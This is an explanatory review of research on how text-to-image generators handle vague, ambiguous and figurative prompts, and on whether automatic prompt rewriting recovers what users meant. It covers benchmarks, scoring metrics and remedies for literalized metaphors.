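# Vague requests to image generators, and whether automatic prompt rewriting recovers what users meant

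## What is the gap between a request and the picture, and where does it come from?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into one or more images. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GPT-Image models and Google's Nano Banana. A prompt can run to a page, but many people type only a few words, and the picture they get is often not the one they had in mind. Many services therefore use a second program, called a rewriter, to reword or expand the prompt before the generator receives it. This step is called prompt rewriting.

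Whether rewriting helps depends on which of two easily confused standards is used to judge it. Prompt alignment is how well the picture matches the words of the prompt. Intent alignment is how well it matches what the user wanted, which the words may not state. That intent can be a certain look or a practical purpose, such as getting people to sign up for a walk. If someone types "a dog" while thinking of an elderly terrier and gets a glossy Labrador, the picture has perfect prompt alignment but poor intent alignment.

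### From prompt to picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. A text encoder, itself a kind of language model, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The generator then fills a canvas with noise determined by a number called the seed, so repeating a prompt reproduces the picture only if the seed is also the same. The generator removes the noise in small steps, and at each one the encoded prompt guides what appears where, a process called conditioning. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) used 20 steps for Sana, a recent open generator, and 50 for the older Stable Diffusion.

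What a user wants can affect the picture only through the encoded words. Yamaki and colleagues give the example "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", where either child may have the telescope. From one seed, Sana produced one picture, in which the boy holds the telescope. A user who meant the girl to have it could try another seed, which might not help, or change the words.

A prompt can describe a room without mentioning the floor, but a picture of the room shows a floor of some material and colour. The seed and the generator's training determine whatever the prompt leaves open.

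### The problem stated formally

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the problem a compact form. Let π be the generator, which maps a prompt *x* to a range of possible images *y*, some likelier than others. Let θ\* be the user's hidden intent, and let *U* measure how well an image satisfies that intent. The best prompt is then

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,U_{\theta^*}(y)\,\right]$$

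The best prompt anyone could write is the one whose pictures would please this user most on average. We average because the same prompt produces different pictures depending on the random seed.

Nobody can solve this directly. A user who writes prompts by hand knows θ\*, at least roughly, but not how π responds to different wordings, so they work by trial and error. A rewriter is a function *g* from prompts to prompts. Its developers can tune it to how π responds, but it does not take θ\* as an input. Wen and colleagues describe this as a two-way information asymmetry.

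The definition limits how often a rewriter can recover what users meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every ten people who type "an app icon for hiking", six will accept only a mountain and four only a boot. A rewriter that always adds a mountain satisfies six in ten, and no rewriter that has only those words to go on can do better with a single picture. One that adds the mountain 60 percent of the time and the boot 40 percent satisfies only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). A better language model can estimate the six-to-four split more accurately, but it can't determine which picture a particular user wants. The limit is higher when more people want the same thing, as with weddings, where nearly everyone wants at least two people in the picture.

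### One request, four ways to miss

The hiking icon comes from a walkthrough by Wen and colleagues, in which Sarah, a hiking enthusiast who has never written prompts, wants an icon for her club's upcoming events. Her five-word prompt can lead to the wrong picture in several ways.

The most obvious problem is that Sarah's prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details she cares about. She hasn't named the main motif, so the system in the walkthrough offers her mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She also hasn't specified the colours or whether the club's initials should appear.

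The words she did write are ambiguous. An icon can be a phone button or a religious painting. Even if she meant the phone kind, she could want the square artwork itself or a picture of a phone with the icon on its screen. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, find the same ambiguity in "a painting of a horse", which could mean an image in a painted style or a scene with a framed painting in it.

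Suppose Sarah then adds that the icon should feel "light as a feather". She wants thin lines and empty space, but the generator may draw a feather on a mountain, an error called literalization.

Other requests fail however plainly she words them. If she asks for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, she probably won't get one. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses a compass on a boat with that constraint as an example of what the best current generators usually get wrong.

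These misses need different fixes. When a detail is missing or a phrase has two meanings, the system lacks information that only Sarah can supply for certain, although a good guess may be enough. The feather went wrong because of the wording. A human reader would understand what she meant, so a program that paraphrases well could convey it. The compass depends on the generator's ability. A rewriter has to handle all of these problems, usually without any sign of which one is present.

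### What descriptions leave out

Hutchinson and colleagues at Google wrote a careful early account of omission. They define a scene as a small piece of a real or imagined world. A text and a picture of the same scene both leave out information, but they leave out different things. A writer can mention a pet without saying what animal it is, while a picture of the pet shows a particular animal from a certain angle in a certain light.

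Some of the omissions they list are defaults that nobody thinks to write down, such as people wearing clothes. Others are objects that the event implies, such as the knife or other tool in "a monkey cutting a cake." Vague words like "tall" don't give an exact measurement. Many details also depend on local convention. A picture of "a man counting money in a car" has to show some country's banknotes and number plates, and put the steering wheel on one side.

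Other gaps concern how a scene is depicted rather than what it contains. The prompt may not specify whether the picture should look like a photograph or a woodcut, how far away the viewer stands, or which way a person faces. These gaps can combine with ambiguous language. In "a house with a tree to the left of it", "left" could mean the viewer's left or the house's, and these are opposite sides if the house faces the viewer.

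When a prompt leaves out a detail, a generator tends to fall back on correlations in its training data. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore expected prompts such as "a boss addressing workers" to yield male bosses. They proposed two responses. One is to keep the picture as vague as the text, with blurred backgrounds, stick figures or people seen from behind. The other, which they call "ambiguity in, diversity out", is to return a set of pictures that covers the plausible readings. They thought the second was more practical because many ambiguities can't be shown in a picture. For example, no picture is neutral between a bat that flies and a bat that hits balls. In the invented example above, a set with one mountain and one boot satisfies all ten people, as long as each can choose from it.

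This position paper describes the gaps and illustrates them with images from Google's Parti generator, but it has no measurements, so it doesn't show how often they cause problems. Its definition of underspecification also includes omissions that users don't care about. Any prompt of reasonable length leaves out nearly everything visible in the picture, and most of that doesn't matter to the person who typed it. Sarah may have strong views on the colour green and none on the number of trees, and nobody can tell from the prompt which omissions matter to her.

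### Words and sentences with two readings

Ambiguity is easier to test than omission because the experimenter can list the possible readings in advance. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested ambiguous prompts on DALL-E 2, the leading generator of that year. People who hear "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" settle on one kind of bat, but DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and the wooden club in 11 of 12 pictures. Across 17 such prompts, with 12 pictures each, it drew both senses in 80.3 percent of the images. It also applied the meaning of a word describing one object to another object. It drew a golden fish every time for "a fish and a gold ingot" but never for "a fish and an ingot".

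That 80 percent figure comes from prompts built to provoke the error. Most of them pair a word's less usual sense with a context that fits both senses. When the researchers entered the words alone, nearly all produced only the default sense, and only "bass" and "date" still produced both. Specifying the sense mostly fixed the problem. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

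Three years later, Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retest in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*. They gave 171 ambiguous English words, one at a time, to 11 open generators and made 50 pictures for each pairing, about 94,000 in all. Crowd workers judged around 95 percent of the pictures free of doubling. The retest left out closed commercial systems and used bare words, which seldom doubled in 2022 either, so the results don't show that doubling fell from 80 percent to 5. They do suggest that doubling is rare when nobody is trying to cause it.

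The more common problem is a clean picture of the wrong thing. Kaskov and colleagues studied this in translated prompts, because many systems translate prompts into English before drawing. The Russian word for a romantic meeting is unambiguous, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit or a calendar day. For 37 such word senses, the open generator Playground 2.5 drew an unintended sense in half of its pictures. When a language model expanded the prompt in Russian before translation, the share fell to 22 percent.

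Rewriting succeeded here because the Russian word already carried the user's meaning, and the expansion protected that meaning from a step that would have destroyed it. A bare English "date" doesn't indicate which sense the user meant, so there is nothing to protect. Kaskov and colleagues also expanded the English words, for a different generator, and the share of pictures showing two senses of a word fell from 5.54 to 5.03 percent by human judgement and from 9.58 to 5.66 percent by an automatic judge. The test didn't measure whether the remaining sense was the intended one, and it couldn't have, because the one-word prompts didn't come from a user who had a sense in mind.

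Sentence structure causes the same problem on a larger scale. In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible readings. In "an elephant and a bird flying", it is unclear whether the elephant is flying too, and in "the girl looks at the red butterfly and bird", whether the bird is also red. Another 355 prompts leave open who a person is, as in "an image of a doctor". The researchers had a person state the intended reading, added that statement to the prompt, and compared the resulting pictures with those from the original prompt. With the two DALL-E models they tried, human raters judged more pictures faithful to the intended reading overall when the statement was added. For sentences like the one about the telescope, though, the added information could make the pictures less faithful.

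In October 2026, Yamaki and colleagues returned to telescope-type sentences with a set of 74. They made five pictures per reading and used two recent AI models to check whether each picture showed that reading. When Sana was given the bare sentence, one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, answered yes 64.1 percent of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because the bare sentence gives the same picture for both readings, so a picture that shows exactly one of them automatically scores 50 percent. For the average to reach 64.1 percent, at least 28 percent of the pictures must have passed both checks, which could happen if, say, both children were holding a telescope.

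Appending a sentence that states the right reading raised the figure to 70.9 percent, but the ambiguous sentence was still in the prompt and apparently still caused some errors. The method that Yamaki and colleagues propose parses the ambiguous sentence and replaces it with a paraphrase that has only one reading ("It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at"). It also adjusts the denoising slightly so that the telescope appears in the right region. This method reached 82.7 percent. The score dropped by 18 points without the paraphrase but by only 0.9 without the denoising adjustment, too little to distinguish from chance. The paraphrase mattered much less on Stable Diffusion, whose older text encoder represents word order poorly.

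*LaViSA* (2026), a benchmark of 700 structurally ambiguous sentences, also supports this conclusion. DALL-E 3 drew each reading from a sentence that spelled it out, without the ambiguous original in the prompt. Two annotators matched the pictures to the right readings more than 90 percent of the time.

So a modern generator with a capable text encoder can usually draw either reading of an ambiguous sentence once the wording rules out the other, and a program can do this rewording. But in all these sentence tests, somebody supplied the correct reading. A rewriter working alone has to pick one, and if it picks wrongly, its unambiguous paraphrase removes the user's chance of getting the right picture by luck.

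### Requests beyond the generator's skill

Image generators get some pictures wrong even when the request is clear. The GenOlympiad benchmark contains 801 prompts that Hu and colleagues designed to be as hard as possible while leaving no doubt about what a correct picture looks like. One prompt is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. Under strict scoring, where a picture must meet every requirement, the best dedicated image generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9.

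Those figures are a poor guide to everyday requests. On *UniGenBench++* (2025), which covers a broad range of ordinary skills, Nano Banana Pro scored 92.7 overall, with 94.5 for pronouns, 85.7 for negation and 90.3 for quantities. On GenOlympiad's quantity and precision prompts, it scored 17.1. Current generators follow clear, moderate instructions well and do badly on exacting ones, so they should manage three pine trees on an icon but probably not thirty-five.

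Rewriting can improve results even when the prompt is already clear. Hu and colleagues had a general language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, and the overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The largest gain, from 6.5 to 55.8, came in the category where the prompt requires a calculation it doesn't spell out, plausibly because the language model worked out the answer (which number each die should show) and the generator only had to draw it. Seven of the other eight categories also improved. Prompts that ask for written text in the picture went from 30.4 to 62.2, and those that test physical consistency from 8.1 to 25.0. The exception was spatial and three-dimensional prompts, where the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. PromptEnhancer, a model trained specifically for rewriting, barely changed the overall score, raising it to 15.1.

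Some of what looks like an inability to draw is thus an inability to work out what to draw, and a rewriter can do that work for the generator. The generator must still handle the rest, such as keeping perspective consistent. None of this involves guessing what the user meant, because these prompts state everything that matters.

### Short prompts and long captions

The way developers train generators also contributes to the gap. A generator learns from pictures paired with captions. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* that when a caption omits a detail, the detail is still in the picture, but the generator doesn't learn to connect it with words. If no caption mentions where the light comes from, the generator gets no practice in following instructions about light.

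Captions in common training collections average only 15 to 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Kaskov and colleagues. In 2023 OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, showed that replacing such captions with detailed machine-written ones made the generator follow prompts markedly better. Other developers adopted the practice. But Kaskov and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a generator trained on long descriptions handles very short ones less well, because they no longer resemble its training data. "An app icon for hiking" is only five words long, so one of the rewriter's jobs, besides guessing what Sarah wants, is to turn it into the kind of text the generator was trained on.

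Longer prompts don't necessarily produce better pictures. Chen and colleagues at ByteDance gave five open generators natural-language prompts of increasing length, and an AI judge rated each generator's pictures from the longest prompts worse than those from its shortest. In a small companion test, they described one photograph at four lengths and asked a generator to recreate it from each description. The longer descriptions elaborated on the same objects and relations without adding any, and the recreations did not get closer to the photograph.

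What did help was information about the image. To measure it, they asked how much easier a caption becomes to predict once a separate model can see the picture it describes:

$$\mathrm{GPG} = \sum_{t} m_t \left[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

Here *I* is the image, *y*ₜ is the caption's *t*-th token, and *m*ₜ is 1 for tokens that carry content and 0 for the rest. A phrase like "red rucksack at the lower left" adds a lot to the sum because it is hard to guess without the picture and easy with it, while a stock phrase that would suit any photograph adds almost nothing. The researchers then trained the same generator on the same images 15 times, each time with a different style of caption. Training error fell in a nearly straight line as this measure rose (correlation −0.984), but it showed no common trend with caption length across styles. The most informative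 captions were structured records with named fields for objects, positions and relations, and they averaged between 447 and 1,374 tokens. Each style had only one training run, on one architecture, so the exact slope may not hold in general. A second measure of caption detail, built differently, ranked the styles in almost the same order.

During training the picture exists, and a program can use it to fill in the fields. When Sarah types her five words there is no picture, so a language model must infer plausible details that the user left unspecified, as Chen and colleagues say. The filled-in record is rich in information about some image, and it suits a generator that has learned from such records. But by the argument from the formal statement, it can hold only as much information about Sarah's intent as her words, together with what people generally want, allow. A thousand tokens about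 a sunlit peak in a flat green style may give her a better-looking icon that still lacks the boot.

### How researchers score pictures automatically

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most studies of rewriting rely at least partly on automatic scores. There are three kinds of score, which differ in what they compare the picture with.

A similarity score measures how close a generated picture is to a target picture. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. Chen and colleagues scored their recreated photograph this way with two different networks, and added a third measure, of visual distance, on which lower is better. To get a target, experimenters show people a picture and ask them to reproduce it with the generator. Because experimenters know what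 people intend to make in this target-image task, they can measure how close the result comes. The task is somewhat artificial, since few people who open an image generator have one exact picture in mind.

Question-answering checks compare a picture with the text of its prompt. A program breaks the prompt into questions such as "is there a mountain?" and "is the mountain green?", and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, answers them from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. CLIPScore, an older metric, gives a single score for the similarity between the prompt and the picture, but it agrees only loosely with human judgement. In GenOlympiad, answers to the easy questions matched people's 94.7 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues did not trust direct answers to hard questions, such as how many dice there are, so their program draws a box around each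 die and counts the boxes.

Such a check measures different things depending on where its questions come from. Questions taken from the prompt measure prompt alignment, so a picture of a mountain gets a perfect score even if the user wanted a boot. Mehrabi and colleagues took their questions from the intended reading ("is the elephant flying?"), so their score measures intent alignment on that one point. Across types of ambiguity, their automatic results correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.83 and 0.75 for the two generators).

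A learned preference score needs neither the target nor the questions. Developers collect many choices that people made between two pictures for the same prompt, and train a model to predict them. ImageReward, from 2023, is a widely used example. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assigns each picture a number *r* and sets the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)), so equal numbers mean an even chance. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardDance* that this method fits poorly with how vision-language models work, which makes it hard to improve the scores just by using bigger models. Some researchers now skip the training and ask a strong vision-language model to compare two pictures directly. Chen and colleagues do this, showing the model each pair in both orders and counting a tie if its choice changes.

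Preference scores capture what the other two kinds miss, such as whether a picture is attractive or a hand has the right number of fingers. But they reflect what people in general tend to choose, so a rewriter can raise them by making every picture a little more like the ones people usually prefer.

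## Why do metaphors and similes come out as real objects, and does rewriting help?

Literalization, the error that may put a feather on Sarah's icon, can also spoil a picture of "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". The sentence describes an island (the tenor) by comparing it to a dragon (the vehicle). A reader pictures rock with a bulging outline, but a generator may add a live dragon or draw one instead of the island.

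Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, use this example and define the error formally. Let *C*ₓ be the set of concepts that a prompt *x* mentions. For any concept *c*, *O*ₓ(*c*) means that *c* should exist as an object of its own in the intended scene, and *G*ᵢ(*c*) means that a viewer can recognise *c* in the image *I*. Literalization occurs when

$$\exists\, c \in C_x :\; \neg O_x(c) \,\wedge\, G_I(c)$$

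In words, the picture shows at least one thing that the prompt mentions but that shouldn't appear as an object. Checks of prompt alignment usually require *G*ᵢ(*c*) for every concept in the prompt, including the dragon, so no picture of the island can pass both tests.

The definition leaves two things to human judgement. *O*ₓ depends on the scene the user intends, which may not be clear from the words. It can also be hard to tell a borrowed shape from an object, because an island with a dragon's outline already looks something like a dragon.

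### How often it happens

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called VISTA, with 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. The prompts come from books, websites, older datasets, human writers and language models, and include similes, metaphors and idioms. None of them requires the picture to show the vehicle, the thing to which the subject is compared. They tested 193 prompts, a tenth of the set, with one picture per prompt from each of five generators.

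A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, then answered four multiple-choice questions about each picture, which asked whether the tenor is still there, whether the vehicle is kept from appearing as an object, whether the scene is coherent, and whether the figurative meaning is clear. Each answer earns 0 to 3 points. These are combined into a V-Score with a maximum of 100, in which the first two questions count for 30 percent each and the other two for 20 percent each.

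The generators did well on everything except keeping the vehicle out of the picture. More than 70 percent of pictures got the top score on each of the other three questions, but only 33.6 percent did on the vehicle question, and 57.9 percent got 0 or 1. GPT-Image-2 (2026) got the top score on that question for 33.2 percent of its pictures, and DALL-E 2 (2022) for 32.3 percent. Four years of progress in drawing seem to have barely helped, even though the test prompts told the generators to use the sentence's figurative meaning as guidance.

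That comparison needs some caution because the scoring may not separate strong generators from weak ones very well. DALL-E 2 also came close to GPT-Image-2 on keeping the tenor (69.3 against 76.7 percent top scores), which is surprisingly good for such an old generator, given that three quarters of the prompts weren't in English.

Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, measured the same error with an object detector, YOLO. It recognises 80 kinds of object, so they used one of these as the vehicle of every simile, like the benches in "The rocks look like benches scattered along the riverbank". One of four small language models wrote each candidate sentence, and the other three judged it. Of 9,108 candidates, 1,576 passed every check by every judge. A picture counted as literalized if YOLO found the vehicle in it.

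By this measure, the rates for five open generators were 0.298 for Dreamlike, 0.325 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 0.349 for FLUX.1, 0.495 for PixArt and 0.614 for Qwen-Image. The error occurred with all 14 sentence patterns and 78 of the 80 objects, so it isn't limited to a few odd words. Three annotators rated how clearly the vehicle was present in 500 of the pictures, and their ratings agreed well with the detector (correlation 0.826).

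Some detections may still be false alarms, since a bench or a person can easily belong in a scene anyway. The researchers didn't report how often YOLO finds the object when a prompt describes the same scene without the simile. The measure also passes images that ignore the simile, such as one of plain rocks on a riverbank that don't suggest benches.

VISTA's scores leave some doubt about whether it matters if the vehicle shows up. About 82 percent of its pictures got full marks for figurative meaning, and enough did badly on the vehicle that at least two in five must have done both. For example, a glass of wine in front of a red sunset still conveys that the sunset is like wine. But annotators in the simile study tended to give a picture lower marks for matching the whole sentence when the vehicle was more visible (correlation −0.601). Those sentences came from language models, not from users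 with a picture in mind, but the simile study is still the better evidence, and it suggests that people usually see literalization as a fault.

### Why generators draw the vehicle

The most likely cause is training. Someone who writes "dragon" in a caption is usually looking at a picture of one, and Ma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary captions contain little figurative language. A generator therefore trains on many images that show what the caption names and very few that leave it out. Developers then compare generators on benchmarks that give credit for each named object, which Ma and colleagues think reinforces the tendency to draw words literally. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by training a generator on figurative captions.

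Wang and colleagues looked for the point inside the text encoder at which the vehicle becomes an object. An encoder is a stack of layers, each reworking the output of the one below, and normally only the final output guides the picture. They used a technique called Diffusion Lens to make pictures from the output of the earlier layers too, and ran YOLO on each picture.

In Dreamlike, the vehicle appeared at some layer for 991 prompts, but later layers removed it from the final picture for 522 of these. In Qwen-Image, it appeared for 1,290 prompts, on average about two thirds of the way through the layers, and remained in the final picture for 967. This is odd, because Qwen-Image's encoder is a language model, which one would expect to handle similes best. Perhaps it conveys every noun so effectively that the generator draws them all. But the five generators also differ in many other ways,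 so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Generators also learn from finished encodings, so a late appearance may only mean that the early layers don't produce recognisable pictures of anything.

The same study tested whether retrying an unchanged prompt helps. In one version, the program changed only the seed, up to five times, and kept the first picture in which YOLO found no vehicle. In the other, it kept the seed but took the encoding from progressively shallower layers. New seeds cut Qwen-Image's rate from 0.614 to 0.244 and Stable Diffusion 3.5's from 0.325 to 0.168. Shallower layers cut PixArt's from 0.495 to 0.176.

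Some of this improvement is automatic, because the detector that chose the pictures also scored them. If every Qwen-Image picture had the same independent 61.4 percent chance of containing the vehicle, all six tries would fail for about 5 percent of prompts, but they failed for 24.4 percent. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same calculation gives about 0.1 percent, but the actual figure was 16.8 percent, about half of the prompts that failed the first time. Unless YOLO was detecting objects that belonged in those scenes, a user with one of these prompts could regenerate the picture many times and still get the vehicle, and only rewording the prompt is likely to help.

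### Checks that miss the error

Question-answering checks, which turn a prompt into questions about the picture, can reward showing a figure of speech as a real object. For the island prompt, the questions may well include whether there is a dragon, and a picture with a dragon scores a point.

Ma and colleagues tried this on 200 pictures made from 40 of their prompts. GPT-5.5 wrote five questions from each prompt without being told which word was the vehicle. The check gave 168 pictures (84 percent) a perfect score, though their V-Scores varied widely. The rank correlation between the two scores was close to zero (−0.042). Consistently higher scores for pictures with the error would have produced a clearly negative correlation, so the check seems mostly insensitive to the error. So many perfect scores also left little variation to correlate with the V-Scores.

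The two scores also ranked the generators differently. GPT-Image-2 came first on the question-answering check but fourth on V-Score, while xAI's Grok Imagine came last on the question-answering check and first on V-Score. The exact order means little because all five V-Scores were within five points of one another and the test used only 40 prompts.

Other common scores have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues compared their human ratings with CLIPScore and PickScore, a learned preference score. Both scores rose somewhat as the vehicle became more visible (correlations of 0.382 and 0.342), but neither was meaningfully correlated with people's ratings of how well the picture matched the sentence (−0.043 and −0.032). A developer who tunes a rewriter to raise these scores therefore has a slight incentive to keep the vehicle, such as the dragon, in the picture.

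### Naming the vehicle before drawing

Language models can usually interpret similes, so one remedy is to have a language model explain the comparison to the image generator. VISTA-Guard, by Ma and colleagues, is a set of written instructions for doing this. The language model first checks whether the prompt contains a figure of speech that needs treatment. If so, it identifies the tenor (the thing being described) and the vehicle (the thing it is compared to). It then writes extra text that keeps the tenor as the subject, rules out the vehicle as an object, and conveys the vehicle's qualities through features such as shape, colour and light. For an Arabic sentence that compares a sunset to wine, the untreated picture had a wine glass in the foreground. With VISTA-Guard, the picture had no glass and the sky had a crimson glow.

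The researchers compared this with a general warning against adding unsupported content. The table gives the average V-Score for each generator.

| Generator | Standard prompt | With general warning | With VISTA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.1 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| DALL-E 2 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 86.3 |
| DALL-E 3 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| Grok Imagine | 79.3 | 81.2 | 84.5 |
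| Average | 78.7 | 80.0 | 86.6 |

VISTA-Guard gained 7.9 points on average and the general warning 1.3. The warning was a strong comparison because it already included an instruction to avoid "overliteralizing" poetic language into extra objects. Even so, it didn't improve the score for keeping the vehicle out (a change of −0.04 on the 0 to 3 scale), while VISTA-Guard raised that score by 1.08, from about 1.6 to 2.6. Warning a generator about figures of speech apparently doesn't help keep the vehicle out unless something also identifies the figurative words. As with the dice in GenOlympiad, the language model works out what to draw and the generator draws it.

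The gain came with a net loss on the other three scores. A rise of 1.08 out of 3 on a question that carries 30 percent of the weight is worth 10.8 points, but the total rose by only 7.9, so the other scores must have fallen by about 2.9 points combined. The same arithmetic gives a net loss for each of the five generators. Ma and colleagues don't break this loss down. Perhaps removing the glass from a sunset makes its likeness to wine a little less clear.

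Some prompts still failed, perhaps partly because VISTA-Guard keeps the original sentence in the prompt, so the word "dragon" still reaches the generator. Yamaki and colleagues found that an ambiguous sentence kept causing errors when they left it beside its explanation. A full paraphrase might work better here too, but Ma and colleagues didn't test one.

The human evidence is limited. Twelve people answered the same four questions about 30 pictures, and their average scores followed GPT-5.5's closely (rank correlation 0.939), with a typical difference of 6.3 points. This reasonably supports using GPT-5.5 as a judge, and a second model gave similar results on the 200-picture subset. But the study didn't have people choose between pictures made with and without VISTA-Guard, and the people who wrote the sentences didn't say what they wanted to see.

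### Earlier rewriters kept the vehicle in

*I Spy a Metaphor* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this problem, used GPT-3 to spell out metaphors for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. GPT-3 learned from five worked examples to list the objects to include, state the implied meaning, and then describe a scene. Given only "My bedroom is a pig sty", DALL-E 2 drew bedrooms that were mostly pink, sometimes with a toy pig, and not very messy. GPT-3's version of the prompt had clothes and garbage everywhere and a pig rooting around in the middle.

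Three professional illustrators who did not know about vehicle avoidance ranked the pictures for 100 metaphors. With the rewritten prompts, the share of DALL-E 2 pictures they called a "lost cause" fell from 16.6 to 6.0 percent, and the average number of changes they thought a picture needed fell from 1.44 to 0.76. Stable Diffusion improved too, but they still called 23.3 percent of its pictures lost causes.

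Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted visual metaphors, which show both sides of a comparison. One of their worked examples turns "My lawyer is a shark" into a shark in a suit. When they built a dataset with this method, they accepted pictures for "Her eyes were like peonies" only if flowers replaced the eyes. VISTA would mark those pictures down for showing the flowers. Both studies find that rewriting helps, but they define success in opposite ways.

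For the dataset, experts also edited 29 percent of GPT-3's descriptions and threw out poor pictures. In a second comparison, the illustrators preferred the pictures from this human-assisted process 45 percent of the time and the fully automatic ones 18 percent, with ties for the rest, so having a person check the meaning still helped a good deal in 2023.

In *ViPE*, Shahmohammadi, Ghosh and Lensch (2023) trained two small language models to do such rewriting, the larger with 345 million parameters. The models learned from visual descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote for about 10 million lines of song lyrics. Thirty people saw pictures for 60 metaphors and chose the one that best conveyed each meaning. They chose pictures made from human experts' descriptions 38.67 percent of the time, from ViPE's 33.61 percent and from ChatGPT's 27.72 percent. Random choice would give each a third, so the differences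 are modest. All three pictures came from rewritten text, so the test didn't measure how much rewriting improved on the original metaphor.

ViPE's training data also shows how a rewriter can add a metaphorical vehicle of its own. For the line "money could be dangerous", GPT-3.5 described a dragon with evil eyes on a pile of gold. That may suit a music video, but a user who wanted a warning poster about debt would get a dragon they hadn't asked for.

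### A rule for when to draw it

In *CMIG*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to decide case by case how much of the vehicle to show. Their language model first lists a few attributes of the vehicle and keeps those that can sensibly apply to the tenor. For "The crowd was a roaring river", it keeps "flowing", "noisy" and "rushing" but drops "wet" and "deep". *The Mind's Eye*, a 2025 system, also begins by separating tenor, vehicle and meaning, but CMIG adds an explicit decision about how much to show.

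How much of the vehicle CMIG includes depends on two judgements, dependency and interference. Dependency is high if the meaning would be much weaker without the vehicle's attributes, and interference is high if a literal drawing of the vehicle would mislead. When interference is high, CMIG leaves the vehicle out. When interference is low, the vehicle dominates the picture if dependency is high and appears only as a faint trace if dependency is low. The picture for "Time is money" shows banknotes and a golden stopwatch, because time has no look of its own. The one for "He is a shining star" shows a man in golden light with no star in the sky, and the one for "The Middle East is fermenting" has no bubbling liquid.

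Trained annotators rated from 1 to 4 how well the pictures conveyed each metaphor. With DALL-E 3, the plain metaphor scored 2.55, ViPE's rewriting 2.68, Chakrabarty and colleagues' method 2.72 and CMIG 3.18. SMIG, an older method that strengthens the vehicle's imagery, scored 3.08 and did slightly better than CMIG on the two other generators tested. Paraphrasing the metaphors with a small language model barely helped. It raised an automatic measure of similarity to the intended meaning from 24.50 to 24.52, compared with 25.12 for CMIG.

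Removing the rule about when to show the vehicle lowered the rating from 3.18 to 2.35, a larger drop than from removing any other single step. The size of that drop is uncertain, because the plain metaphor was rated 2.02 in this test and 2.55 in the main one. But it makes sense that the rule matters, since in a sample of 100 metaphors, the vehicle overwhelmed the scene in 10 pictures with SMIG and in 3 with CMIG.

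CMIG still failed on 16 of those 100 metaphors, compared with 22 for SMIG. It also slightly worsened results on literal prompts, though a detector that let those prompts through unchanged removed almost all of the loss. A service that rewrites every request would need a detector like that, since most requests are literal.

### Idioms, puns and pictures that need both

Idioms are a harder case, because someone can know every word in one and still not know what it means. They were consistently difficult for the generators in VISTA. Das, Guha and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When Meaning Isn't Literal*, when they made pictures for 3,533 Hindi, Bengali and Thai idioms. The Hindi phrase for running away is literally "to become nine two eleven", and some pictures contained "9+2=11", even though GPT-4o had written the prompts from explanations of the idioms' meanings. Annotators discarded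 such pictures, added context to the prompts and tried again.

*SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025), a competition on understanding idioms, needed both literal and idiomatic pictures of phrases such as "bad apple". It had people steer Midjourney, a commercial image generator, by hand under expert supervision. Neither project relied on a program alone to get the meaning right, though neither reports how often the first attempt failed.

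Sometimes a picture should show a phrase's literal meaning as well as its figurative one. A visual pun on "butterflies in the stomach", for example, needs both butterflies and a nervous person. In *Visual Puns from Idioms*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-Image draw 1,000 English idioms and asked vision-language models to guess each idiom from its picture. The best guesser, GPT-5, got 52.3 percent right when the image prompt was just the idiom, and 67.6 percent when a language model had first written out a scene. Up to four rounds of revising the prompt based on the resulting picture raised this to 79.8 percent.

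Those figures show that rewriting makes idioms easier to recognise, but not that the pictures work as puns, because a purely literal drawing of butterflies in a stomach also lets viewers recognise the idiom. No people judged whether the pictures conveyed the nervousness.

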